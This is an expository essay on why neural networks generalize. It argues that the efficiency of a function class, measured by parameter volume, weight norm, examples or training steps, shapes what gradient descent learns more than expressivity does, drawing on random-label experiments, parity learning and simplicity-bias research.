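# Why the efficiency of a function class, not its expressivity, shapes what models learn

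## Many functions fit the same training data

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its function class is the set of functions the formula can compute as the parameters vary, together with the way parameters map to functions. The expressivity of a class is the range of functions it can represent or approximate, regardless of the resources required. Its efficiency is how little it needs, in examples, training time or some other resource, to represent or learn a given function. Large networks can compute vast numbers of functions that agree on every training example but differ on other inputs. Expressivity therefore doesn't determine which function a network learns, and a good deal of deep learning research tries to explain the outcome through efficiency.

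### How a network learns from examples

Supervised learning starts with a set of labeled inputs. CIFAR-10, a standard collection for testing image classifiers, holds 60,000 small photographs, each with one of ten labels such as "frog" or "truck". The goal is to find a function from photographs to labels that is also correct for photographs outside the collection.

Most of a network's parameters are weights, which set how strongly one unit influences another. We write θ for the full list of parameters. Each choice of θ fixes one function, but many choices can give the same function. A common kind of unit, the ReLU, outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. If we double everything that feeds into a ReLU and halve the weights that lead out of it, the network's outputs stay the same. Two classes can therefore contain the same functions but differ in how many settings of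 θ produce each one, or in how large the weights must be. This is why the definition of a function class includes the map from θ to functions as well as the set of functions.

Training begins from a random θ. A loss function L(θ) measures how far the network's outputs lie from the correct labels, averaged over the training examples. Gradient descent then repeats one small correction:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

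Here the gradient, ∇L, is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate, η, sets the step size. The commonly used version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step. Practitioners often add weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step.

The training error is the share of training examples that the resulting function gets wrong. The test error is the same share on examples not used in training, which estimates the function's error on new inputs from the same source. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, call the difference between training error and error on new inputs the generalization gap. Gradient descent computes its updates from the training examples alone.

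### Counting the functions that fit

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied networks that take seven bits as input and return one bit. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, and a function assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. If a learner sees the correct output for 64 of the inputs, the other 64 outputs can each still be 0 or 1, so 2⁶⁴ functions, nearly 2 × 10¹⁹, fit the training data perfectly.

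On each of the 64 unseen inputs, exactly half of the functions that fit the training data output 0 and half output 1. A learner that picks one of these functions at random will therefore be right about half the time on unseen inputs, as Mingard and colleagues found when they simulated such a learner. Seeing more examples does not help with the inputs that remain. After 127 labels, two functions still fit, and they give different outputs for the last input.

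The numbers are even larger for real data sets. With ten classes, a test set of 10,000 images can be labeled in 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways, all compatible with a perfect training score.

The no-free-lunch theorems generalize this point. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compared learning algorithms by their errors on inputs outside the training set. Averaged over all possible two-class problems, every algorithm scores 50% on these inputs. Cross-validation, the usual practice of choosing the algorithm that did best on held-out data, does no better on this average than choosing the one that did worst.

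To predict better than chance, then, a learner must favour the fitting functions that suit the problems it meets. Wolpert's later restatement, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), expresses this as an inner product, a sum over all target functions that measures how well the algorithm matches the distribution of targets.

The no-free-lunch theorems average over all problems, and Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that this average has very little to do with the problems people care about. They measure structure by description length, the number of bits needed to specify something in a given language; its minimum over all programs is the Kolmogorov complexity. Few functions have short descriptions. A function of seven bits can be written out as a table of its 128 outputs, and fewer than two in a million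 such functions have a program at least 20 bits shorter than the table. An average over all functions is therefore almost entirely an average over patternless ones, where the seen labels carry no information about the unseen ones. By contrast, Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of real data sets far below the length that random labels would need. The theorems still allow one learner to do well across many real problems if those problems share some structure and the learner favors functions with that structure.

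### The random-label experiment

The classical explanation of generalization relied on the function class having limited capacity, which measures how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels. If capacity is small relative to the number of examples, a theorem guarantees that, with high probability, training error is close to true error for every function in the class, and so for whichever one training picks. In 2016 it was still an open possibility that trained networks met some version of this condition despite their size, perhaps because gradient descent could reach only a modest part of what the architecture could express.

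Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested that possibility in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced the label of each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with a random one, then trained standard networks without changing the architecture, the optimizer or its settings. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, even though the labels no longer had any relationship to the images, and training took only a small constant factor longer. The figures below come from runs without data augmentation or weight decay.

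| Network | Training accuracy, real labels | Test accuracy, real labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

Random guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also tested random labels on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The network reached 95.20% accuracy on the training set and 0.11% on the test set. The networks also fitted CIFAR-10 when random noise replaced the images.

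A theorem in the same work shows that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples with d numbers each, which helps explain the outcome in terms of expressivity. For the cropped CIFAR-10 images, that is 102,352 weights, far fewer than the small Inception network's 1,649,402 parameters. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, but the experiment showed that ordinary gradient descent finds them.

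The small Inception network had a generalization gap of about 90 percentage points on random labels and about 14 on real ones. Architecture, parameter count and optimizer were identical in the two runs, so no quantity that depends on these alone can account for the difference. This rules out the usual measures of capacity. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, it also rules out the explanation that training can reach only a small part of the class, because one run reached a function that memorized noise. Explicit regularization, meaning deliberate measures against overfitting, does not explain the network's performance on real labels either. Adding random cropping and weight decay raised its test accuracy on them from 85.75% to 89.05%, a useful gain but a small part of its improvement over chance.

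The capacity theorems are still true, but large networks don't meet their conditions. A network that can store 50,000 arbitrary labels can still learn something more general when the labels have a pattern, so the experiment didn't show that networks memorize real data the way they memorize noise. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht warn in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) that proving training will drive the loss to zero may reveal nothing about generalization, since optimization succeeds on random labels too.

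### Inductive bias and where it comes from

Inductive bias is the standard name for whatever leads a learner to choose one function over another when both fit the training data. The term goes back to Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined a bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples, a definition Gordon and desJardins quote in their survey. A bias can be a restriction, when the class excludes some functions, or a preference, when the class contains both candidates and the learner tends towards one. Preference matters most for large networks because they exclude so few functions.

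Part of the preference comes from the architecture. In the table above, the Inception network and the fully connected network have similar numbers of parameters and both fit the real labels perfectly, but the Inception network classifies 86% of new images correctly, compared with 52% for the fully connected network.

Initialization also affects which function a network learns. Mingard and colleagues trained the same ten-layer network on seven-bit functions, drawing the initial weights either with a standard spread or with one eight times as wide. Both networks fitted their 64 training examples. The wider spread led to much worse predictions on the remaining inputs when the target function was simple, but both networks predicted badly when it was very complex. The results differ because the spread of the initial weights changes the prior over functions, which is the probability that randomly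 drawn parameters compute a given function.

A model with two weights and one training example shows how the optimizer affects which solution is learned. Suppose the model outputs w₁ + w₂ and the correct answer is 2. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit, including (1, 1), (2, 0) and (50, −48). The gradient is always the same for both weights, so gradient descent from (0, 0) changes them by equal amounts and arrives at (1, 1). This is the fitting pair with the smallest weights, even though the loss has no term favoring small weights. The result also depends on the starting point. If gradient descent starts at (3, −1), it stays there because that pair already fits.

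Training data can also carry a bias beyond the labels that every candidate function must match. Engineers routinely add shifted or cropped copies of each image, which builds in the assumption that such changes don't affect the label. On ImageNet, data augmentation alone raised the test accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' network from 59.80% to 72.95%. A bias that helps on one data set can still hurt on another, which is again the no-free-lunch point.

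### Sparse parity

Image collections are awkward for testing ideas about inductive bias, because nobody can write down the true function. Theorists therefore often turn to sparse parity. Each input is a list of d numbers, every one of them +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The learner does not know which k. In the smallest interesting case there are three inputs, of which two matter, say the first and the third:

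| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Label (x₁ × x₃) | Wrong guess (x₁ × x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

The wrong guess includes one of the two relevant inputs but matches the label in only four of the eight rows, which is chance accuracy. The first input alone does no better, and neither does the third. In general, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) state in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that the product of any wrong subset has zero correlation with the label over uniformly random inputs, so a learner can be nearly right and still have chance accuracy.

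The task nonetheless requires few examples to identify the answer. In a typical set-up, such as the one in *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), three of 40 inputs matter, which makes 9,880 possible subsets. Each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong subsets, so 20 examples will almost always leave only the correct one. Finding it is harder for algorithms that learn from noisy averages over the data, which include gradient descent when the noise level is fixed. For these algorithms, Barak and colleagues cite a lower bound that grows as dᵏ, which here is 40³ = 64,000 before constants.

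Parity also shows inductive bias in a case where we can count the functions that fit the training data. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained a Transformer (the design behind current language models) and a multilayer perceptron (a plain fully connected network) on a parity of eight inputs out of 16. Both saw 8,000 training examples out of 65,536 possible inputs. At least 2⁵⁷⁵³⁶ functions fit this training set, and memorizing the examples would have brought the training loss to zero, yet both networks learned the parity and classified new inputs perfectly. Their biases differed in some ways, since the Transformer was less prone to memorizing errors when labels were noisy, while the perceptron did better on longer parities. However, Paren's models also differed in size, learning rate and regularization, so architecture may not fully explain these differences.

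### The efficiency hypothesis

One proposed explanation for these preferences is that, among the functions that fit the training data, training tends to produce those that are efficient for the function class. "Efficient" has at least five meanings in the literature: a function may occupy a large share of parameter space, need only small weights, need few examples, need few training steps, or take little computation to run. Many authors would call such functions simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this word can imply, without argument, that the functions will be accurate on new data. They know of no theorem that links an individual function's simplicity to its accuracy on new data in the way that capacity theorems do for whole classes. Even if training favours efficient functions, whether they are the right ones depends on the data and on what the designers wanted. A function can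 also be efficient by one measure and inefficient by another. Three-input parity on 40 inputs needs about 20 examples but takes gradient descent a great many steps, so the hypothesis predicts nothing about it until someone specifies the measure.

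## Expressing a function and expressing it cheaply

The best-known theorem about the expressivity of neural networks is that networks of unlimited size can approximate any continuous function. Several other function classes can too, and the theorem does not give the required network size. For arbitrary functions of many inputs, that size is astronomical. Networks of practical size can therefore represent only functions with some helpful structure, and some of those are still very hard to learn.

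### Universal approximation

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls a class of functions a universal approximator if, for every continuous function g on a closed and bounded region and every tolerance ε > 0, the class contains a function f with |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε at every point x of the region. A network with one hidden layer of m units computes

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ)

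where σ is the activation function, such as the ReLU, and the a's, w's and b's are the parameters. According to the universal approximation theorem, these networks form a universal approximator if σ is continuous and not a polynomial, and if m can be as large as necessary.

Polynomials are also universal approximators if their degree isn't limited, by the older Stone–Weierstrass theorem. (The theorem for networks excludes a polynomial σ because a hidden layer of such units can't produce a polynomial of higher degree than σ, however many units it has.) Polynomials have never rivaled neural networks at recognizing photographs, so universal approximation can't explain what networks are good at.

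People often summarize the theorem with the phrase "given enough neurons", which doesn't specify how many are enough. Zhao proves a one-input version with threshold units, which output 0 below some input value and 1 above it. Suppose the target function is defined on the interval from 0 to 1 and never changes faster than its input. To keep the error to at most 0.1, we cut the interval into ten equal pieces and place a unit at each cut, with an output weight equal to the change in the target since the previous cut. On each piece, the network then outputs the target's value at the left end, which is within 0.1 of the target everywhere on that piece. This network is a lookup table with ten entries. With two inputs the table needs 10 × 10 = 100 entries, and with d inputs it needs 10ᵈ.

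### The curse of dimensionality

Cleverer constructions can't avoid this growth in general. DeVore, Howard and Micchelli (1989), in *Optimal nonlinear approximation*, set a limit for functions with smoothness r, which roughly means that the first r derivatives exist and stay within fixed bounds. To approximate every such function of d inputs to within ε, a method needs a number of parameters N that satisfies

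N ≥ c · ε^(−d/r)

where c does not depend on ε. Splines, a classical tool that joins polynomial pieces together, are already optimal in this sense. Mathematicians call the exponential growth with d the curse of dimensionality.

In *A Perspective*, Poggio (2026) gives an example with 1,000 inputs, a smoothness of 1 and an error of 0.1. Ignoring the constant, the formula gives 0.1^(−1000) = 10¹⁰⁰⁰ parameters, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Real inputs can be larger than this, since a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers. Smoother targets need fewer parameters, but even a smoothness of 10 requires 10¹⁰⁰.

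The limit applies only when the parameters depend continuously on the target, so that a small change in the target requires only a small change in the parameters. Yarotsky (2017), in *Quantified advantage of discontinuous weight selection in approximations with deep neural networks*, points out that neural networks need not meet this condition, because practitioners optimize the weights for one target without regard to others. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk (2019), in *The phase diagram of approximation rates for deep neural networks*, show that without the condition, ReLU networks need at best about ε^(−d/2r) parameters, which lowers Poggio's figure to 10⁵⁰⁰.

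The networks that achieve this pack many numbers into the digits of a single weight and use many layers to read them out one at a time. The total information in the weights still grows as ε^(−d/r), so they use fewer parameters only by storing them at extremely high precision. Parameter count can therefore understate how much information a network needs to express a function.

### Functions built from small steps

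These limits concern the hardest functions of a given smoothness. Functions that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length, have a structure that avoids the problem. For each input length, a Boolean circuit with a polynomial number of gates can compute such a function. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, each of which takes one or two bits and outputs one bit. A neural network can imitate each gate with a few units, so it also needs only a polynomial number of units.

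Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, build a theory of deep learning on this fact. They call a function compositionally sparse if it is a composition of polynomially many simpler functions, each with at most a small constant number of inputs. By translating programs into circuits, they prove that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse. If each simpler function has two inputs, the curse of dimensionality applies to each one separately, in two dimensions instead of d. A deep network whose connections match the composition needs about d · ε⁻² parameters, while a network with one hidden layer can need ε⁻ᵈ. In Poggio's case, that is 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 parameters instead of 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

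Theorems called depth separations identify functions that deep networks can compute with far fewer units than shallow ones need. Zhao presents one by Telgarsky that starts from the tent map, a function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as its input goes from 0 to 1. Three ReLU units can compute this single tooth. Each further copy in a chain doubles the number of teeth, so 20 copies use 60 units and produce a zigzag with 2¹⁹ = 524,288 teeth. The zigzag bends at the top of each tooth and between teeth, and a network with one hidden layer gains at most one bend per unit, so it would need more than a million units to compute the zigzag exactly. The theorem also covers approximation. For every sufficiently large L, there is a function that a network can compute with a number of layers and units proportional to L², but that every network with at most L layers and 2ᴸ units misses by at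 least 1/32 on average.

Functions without too much rapid oscillation can also avoid the curse of dimensionality. Barron's theorem, which Zhao also covers, measures this oscillation using the function's Fourier transform. It shows that one hidden layer of k units can approximate such a function with a mean squared error proportional to 1/k, where the number of inputs does not appear in the exponent. For the Gaussian function, for example, the measure of oscillation grows no faster than the square root of the number of inputs.

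The compositional-sparsity theorem explains less than it might seem to because it covers every function a computer can calculate quickly, including ciphers designed so that nobody could work them out from examples. Danhofer and colleagues acknowledge this, citing a 1986 result by Goldreich and coauthors that if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, no efficient algorithm can learn every polynomial-size circuit from examples.

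Poggio makes the stronger claim that sparsity keeps training tractable because the number of parameters is not exponential. Parity, discussed below, is a counterexample if the data contain only inputs and final answers. Poggio also predicts that engineers should be able to delete most of the weights in a Transformer's feed-forward layers with little loss, and mentions evidence that up to 99% can be removed from some language models. This evidence fits the theory, though a network might have many dispensable weights for other reasons.

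Some researchers go further and describe deep learning as a form of program synthesis, a search for simple programs that reproduce the data. On this hypothesis, gradient descent uses a feasible amount of computation to do something similar to Solomonoff induction, an idealized and uncomputable method that gives more weight to shorter programs. The best evidence comes from studying the internals of trained networks. In the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, researchers found a car detector that combines the outputs of detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies. Such cases show that networks can learn program-like solutions, but clean examples are rare and it is unclear how typical they are. The hypothesis also lacks a definition of when two settings of continuous weights implement the same program, and an explanation of how gradient descent finds short programs when direct search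 takes exponential time.

### The parity of 20 bits

Parity shows how much the efficiency of expressing a function depends on the available building blocks. The parity of 20 bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. If we write 0 as +1 and 1 as −1, parity is the product of all 20 inputs, so it is the parity task from the previous section with every input relevant.

Suppose we compute the parity of 20 bits using only an OR of ANDs. Each AND checks the values of some of the bits, and the OR outputs 1 if any check succeeds. Lecture slides from the Indian Institute of Science include a short proof that this takes many ANDs. If an AND checked only 19 bits, it would give the same result whatever the last bit was, but flipping that bit changes the parity. Every AND must therefore check all 20 bits, so it recognizes exactly one input. Half of the 2²⁰ inputs have odd parity, so we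 need 2¹⁹ = 524,288 ANDs. *Parity, Circuits, and the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy* (Furst, Saxe and Sipser, 1984) credits Lupanov's 1961 work with showing that the size of two-layer parity circuits grows exponentially with the number of bits.

A third layer greatly reduces the number of gates needed. The construction in the IISc slides splits the bits into groups, computes the parity of each group, and combines the results. With five groups of four bits, 97 gates are enough: 80 ANDs for the group parities and their opposites, and 16 ORs and a final AND to combine them.

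A chain of XOR gates is smaller still. An XOR gate outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The first gate takes bits 1 and 2, each later gate takes the previous result and the next bit, and the 19th gate outputs the parity. The chain stays small even without XOR as a basic part, because we can make each XOR from four AND, OR and NOT gates, for a total of 76.

One hidden layer is enough to compute parity if its units can add. *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* (2026) proves that N ReLU units in a single layer can compute the parity of N bits, which extends earlier results for threshold-like units. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) gives an older construction that uses slightly more than 3N/2 ReLU units. Parity depends only on how many inputs are −1, which can be determined from their sum, and a unit can compute that sum by giving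 every input a weight of 1. As the sum of 20 inputs goes from −20 to 20 in steps of 2, the correct output alternates between +1 and −1. Twenty ReLU units can trace this zigzag with output weights no larger than 2.

ReLU networks can also compute parity with a lookup table. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023) describes a network that does this with one unit for each of the 2ᵏ combinations of the k relevant bits, alongside a four-unit network that computes three-bit parity from the sum of the bits. For 20 bits, the lookup network has 1,048,576 hidden units. If we write out the weights in the simplest way, its weight norm is about 20,000, compared with 56 for the 20-unit network. A class of wide enough networks contains both solutions, and they compute the same function. We therefore judge how efficiently a class expresses a function by the function's most efficient implementation in that class.

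### Five kinds of cost

Each of the five measures of cost named in the previous section depends on something besides the function itself.

| Cost | What it measures | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter volume | The share of parameter space that computes the function (a larger share means a cheaper function) | The architecture and the distribution of the random weights |
| Weight norm | The smallest overall weight size that computes the function | The architecture |
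| Examples | How many labeled examples the learner needs to identify the function | Which rival functions the learner considers, and errors in the labels |
| Training steps | How many updates the network needs to learn the function | The optimizer, the learning rate and the initial weights |
| Running time | How much computation it takes to evaluate the function on one input | The available operations, and how many can run in parallel |

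Unlike the other measures, running time does not distinguish between the functions an ordinary feedforward network can express, because the network does the same amount of arithmetic whatever its weights are. Running time differs between functions only if we compare the smallest or shallowest network that can compute each one, or if the model can vary its number of steps, as a language model does when it writes out its reasoning.

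A function can be efficient by most of these measures, and a model can still fail to learn it. Suppose a learner sees strings of 100 bits and knows that each label is the parity of some fixed subset of the bits, but doesn't know that the subset is all 100. A chain of 99 XOR gates computes the function. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets, but by the same halving as in the 40-input case, 110 random examples will almost always identify the right one. Finding it also takes little computation. Each example gives a linear equation modulo 2, with 100 unknowns that record which bits are in the subset. Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for linear equations, solves the system in roughly a million elementary steps.

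Researchers nevertheless believe that ordinary gradient training can't learn this function in feasible time, because the gradients contain almost no information about which bits matter. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) gives a theorem that gradient descent cannot learn the class of parities in polynomially many steps. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) shows that even a single fixed parity is hard to learn.

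The latter work also proves that one hidden ReLU layer with modest weights can represent parity exactly, so lack of expressivity is not the reason. Local minima are not the whole explanation either. *Benign Loss Landscapes* studies a tree-shaped model that computes n-bit parity with n − 1 XOR nodes, and proves that it has no minimum-norm spurious local minima. A downhill path exists from a half-learned state, but the loss surface around that state is so flat that the path is very hard to detect.

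The same function would be easy to learn from different data. If each example also listed the running parity after every bit, the learner would only have to discover that each entry is the XOR of the previous entry and the current bit. Danhofer and colleagues state more generally that any efficiently computable function is learnable if there are training sets for each of its parts. They suggest that step-by-step text provides such training sets for language models.

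Zhang and colleagues' networks took only a small constant factor longer to fit random labels than real ones, so random labels require few training steps. They do require the maximum number of examples, however, because each label gives no information about the others and the learner has to see them all.

### The argument and an objection

The thesis that efficiency shapes what models learn has the following premises:

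1. A large network's function class contains many functions that fit the training data equally well.
2. By at least one measure, these functions differ in how much they cost the class.
3. Training tends to produce a fitting function that is cheap by that measure.
4. In real tasks, the function that people want also tends to be cheap by that measure.

Counting arguments and the random-label experiment establish the first premise. The second is easy to accept because implementations of the same function can require very different amounts of resources, and a table of random labels has no short implementation. Most of the disagreement is about the third, which is an empirical claim about training. Approximation theorems can't support it because they concern only which functions exist in the class.

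The third premise can also become circular. If "cheap" means "reached in few training steps", then the claim that training finds cheap functions is nearly true by definition. To make a real prediction, we need to define "cheap" by something we can measure without running the training in question, such as parameter volume or weight norm.

The first three premises together imply that efficiency influences which function a network learns. The fourth explains why the learned function so often works on new data. It fails when a more efficient function fits the training data as well as the one the designers wanted.

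Expressivity does matter, and sometimes decides the outcome, because no training method can find a function outside the class. A linear classifier cannot compute the XOR of two bits, so no amount of data will teach it to. Telgarsky's theorem excludes some functions from networks of limited depth in the same way.

A network of a given size cannot express functions that need more units or layers than it has, so even this limit on expressivity is a matter of efficiency. Larger networks can express more of the functions people want, but also more rivals that fit the same data. When a network can express both the intended function and a rival, expressivity cannot explain why training finds one instead of the other.

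## Simplicity as a share of parameter space

The first of the five costs is parameter volume, the share of parameter space that computes a function. In small networks, we can estimate these shares without training. There is good evidence that the functions with the largest shares are simple. It is less clear whether every simple function has a large share, or whether the shares determine which functions gradient descent finds.

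### The prior over functions

Suppose we draw a network's parameters θ at random. The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that the network then computes the function f:

P(f) = ∫ 1[f_θ = f] p(θ) dθ

Here p(θ) is the probability density of the random draw, f_θ is the function that the parameters θ compute, and 1[f_θ = f] equals 1 if that function is f and 0 otherwise. The integral is the total probability of drawing parameters that compute f. If the draw is uniform over some region, P(f) is the fraction of the region's volume in which the parameters compute f.

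These shares can be uneven even for a single threshold unit with one input bit x. The unit outputs 1 if wx + b is positive and 0 otherwise, and we draw w and b uniformly between −1 and 1. The class can express all four functions of one bit, but the two constant functions each have a share of 3/8, while the function that copies the bit and the function that flips it each have a share of 1/8.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured the prior of a larger network with seven input bits and two hidden layers of 40 units. They trained it on 1,000 randomly chosen functions and it fitted all of them perfectly, so it can probably express almost all of the 2¹²⁸ functions of seven bits. They also drew 100 million random settings of the parameters. Some functions came up many times, with probabilities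 many orders of magnitude above the uniform value. If all functions had equal shares of parameter space, a sample of this size would almost certainly contain no function twice.

The common functions were simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of its 128 outputs and measured the string's Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is related to file compression methods. A constant function gives 128 copies of the same digit and scores very low, while most strings score close to the maximum. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose. Other complexity measures, such as the length of the shortest Boolean expression, showed the same correlation.

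This pattern agrees with an upper bound that Dingle and coauthors had proposed for a wide range of input-output maps in science and engineering:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

K̃(f) is a computable approximation to the Kolmogorov complexity of f. The constants a and b depend on the map and on the approximation, but not on f. a sets how quickly the bound falls as complexity rises, and b moves the whole bound up or down. For the seven-bit network, Valle Pérez and colleagues fitted a ≈ 0.38 and b ≈ 0. Ten extra units of complexity therefore lower the bound by a factor of 2³·⁸, or about 14, and 100 extra units lower it by a factor of about 270 billion. They note that the bound is not fully rigorous for short strings and computable approximations, so the support for applying it to networks is mainly empirical.

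### Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff induction

The bound is a weaker form of the coding theorem, a result about random programs. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs f on a fixed universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. Suppose we feed this computer the results of coin tosses until they form a complete program. A particular program of length ℓ then appears with probability 2^(−ℓ), and the probability of f, which we write as P_U(f), is the sum over all programs that output f. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, gives Levin's result on this probability:

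2^(−K(f)) ≤ P_U(f) < 2^(−K(f) + c)

The constant c depends on the computer but not on f. The lower limit holds because the shortest program alone contributes 2^(−K(f)). The upper limit means that all the longer programs for f together can raise its probability by at most a constant factor.

Solomonoff induction is Bayesian learning with P_U as the prior. The learner discards every program that contradicts the data and weights each remaining program of length ℓ by 2^(−ℓ). If a computable process generated the data, the learner's total expected error stays below a limit proportional to that process's Kolmogorov complexity, however much data arrives. No computer can do this exactly, partly because some programs never halt and there is no general way to tell which ones.

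Researchers often present Solomonoff induction as a mathematical foundation for Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, doubts this for two reasons. First, Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of universal computer. Changing the computer alters a string's complexity by at most a constant, which matters little for very long strings. But for any one string, a suitable choice of computers can make the difference as large as we like. Second, Solomonoff's method is reliable because it gives every hypothesis in a very large class at least some fixed fraction of the weight, a property called universal dominance. The same predictors can be defined without reference to short descriptions, so it's unclear what the preference for simplicity contributes.

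### Ordered and chaotic networks

A correlation between probability and simplicity doesn't prove that the prior is the reason networks generalize. A better test is to change the prior and keep the set of functions the same, which is what Mingard and colleagues did with the ten-layer network described earlier. Its units use tanh, an S-shaped activation function. When the standard deviation of the random weights, σ, is small, the network is in an ordered regime, where similar inputs produce similar signals in every layer. When σ is large enough, the network becomes chaotic, and small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. The network can express every seven-bit function in both regimes. (In ReLU networks, σ has almost no effect on the prior.)

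As we saw, the network with σ = 1 predicted unseen outputs of simple functions much better than the network with σ = 8. The explanation depends on how many functions there are at each level of complexity. That number grows roughly as 2^K. If each function of complexity K has probability 2^(−αK), the total probability of all functions at that level is about

2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1 − α)K)

With α = 1, the two factors cancel, and a random network is equally likely to have any level of complexity. With α = 0.9, functions with 100 more bits of complexity are each 2⁹⁰ times less likely, but together they are about 1,000 times more likely. A slightly weaker preference for simplicity can therefore produce mostly complex functions.

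Mingard and colleagues found that random networks with σ = 1 were nearly equally likely to compute functions at each level of complexity. For σ = 8, they estimated that the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function, but complex functions outnumbered them so heavily that random networks mostly computed complex ones. The two networks still differed after training. Over 1,000 random starts, the function that the σ = 1 network reached most often was typically simpler than the target, while the σ = 8 network usually reached more complex ones.

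The prior also allowed them to predict the results of training. By Bayes' rule, seeing a training set S removes the functions that contradict it and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. If ε is 10%, it has about one chance in 850 of fitting 64 examples. Grouping functions by complexity gives the approximation

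P(K | S) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε_K)^m

where P(K) is the total prior probability of functions with complexity K, and ε_K is the error of the most accurate functions at that level. The first factor comes from the architecture and the random draw, and the second comes from the data. The product closely matched the complexities of the functions that SGD found, for both values of σ and for several targets and training set sizes.

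In another experiment, Mingard and colleagues limited expressivity by discarding every function above a chosen complexity. Once the limit was high enough to include the target, raising it further hardly changed the error of the σ = 1 network, which had a suitable prior, but the error of a learner with no preference among fitting functions rose in proportion to the limit.

The evidence from images is weaker. Fully connected networks trained on 1,000 handwritten MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs also made more errors as σ increased. These networks are too large for the full Bayesian calculation, so Mingard and colleagues could only argue that the same mechanism was probably responsible.

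### Two claims about simple functions

The statement that networks have a prior towards simple functions combines two claims:

- **Claim A:** every function with a large share of parameter space is simple.
- **Claim B:** every simple function has a large share of parameter space.

The bound P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b) supports only claim A. It limits how large a share of parameter space a function of a given complexity can have, so it still allows a simple function to have a tiny share or none.

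Claim A is also true of almost any function class that we can describe briefly. If a short program can compute the prior, we can use the prior to build a code in which the codeword for f takes about −log₂ P(f) bits. The program and the codeword together specify f, so K(f) ≤ −log₂ P(f) + c for some constant c, which rearranges to P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c). This argument also applies to linear classifiers, where the XOR of two bits has a share of exactly zero. For a universal computer, claim B holds too, because the shortest program for f gives it a share of at least 2^(−K(f)).

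Without claim B, a learner is not guaranteed to learn every simple function from few examples. A Bayesian learner predicts each label by averaging over the prior. If f is the true function, the learner gives the whole sequence of correct labels a probability of at least P(f), because f predicts all of them. Its total loss in bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability, so it is at most −log₂ P(f). If every function's share is at least 2^(−βK(f)) for some constant β, the learner's loss on a function with a 50-bit description is at most 50β bits, however many inputs there are. If claim B fails, the same function might have a share of 2^(−1,000,000). The limit on the loss would then be a million bits, and the learner might need about a million yes-or-no labels to learn the function.

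Parity seems to be a counterexample to claim B in at least one kind of network. In the thesis cited above, Mingard studied a network with one hidden layer and first-layer weights of −1, 0 or 1. Each setting of this network corresponds to an OR of ANDs, the type of formula that needed 524,288 ANDs for the parity of 20 bits. Mingard drew 100 million random settings with four input bits and found all but 631 of the 65,536 possible functions. Parities had much smaller shares than functions that output 1 on only a few inputs, even when their shortest formulas were equally long. The gap widened as the number of input bits grew.

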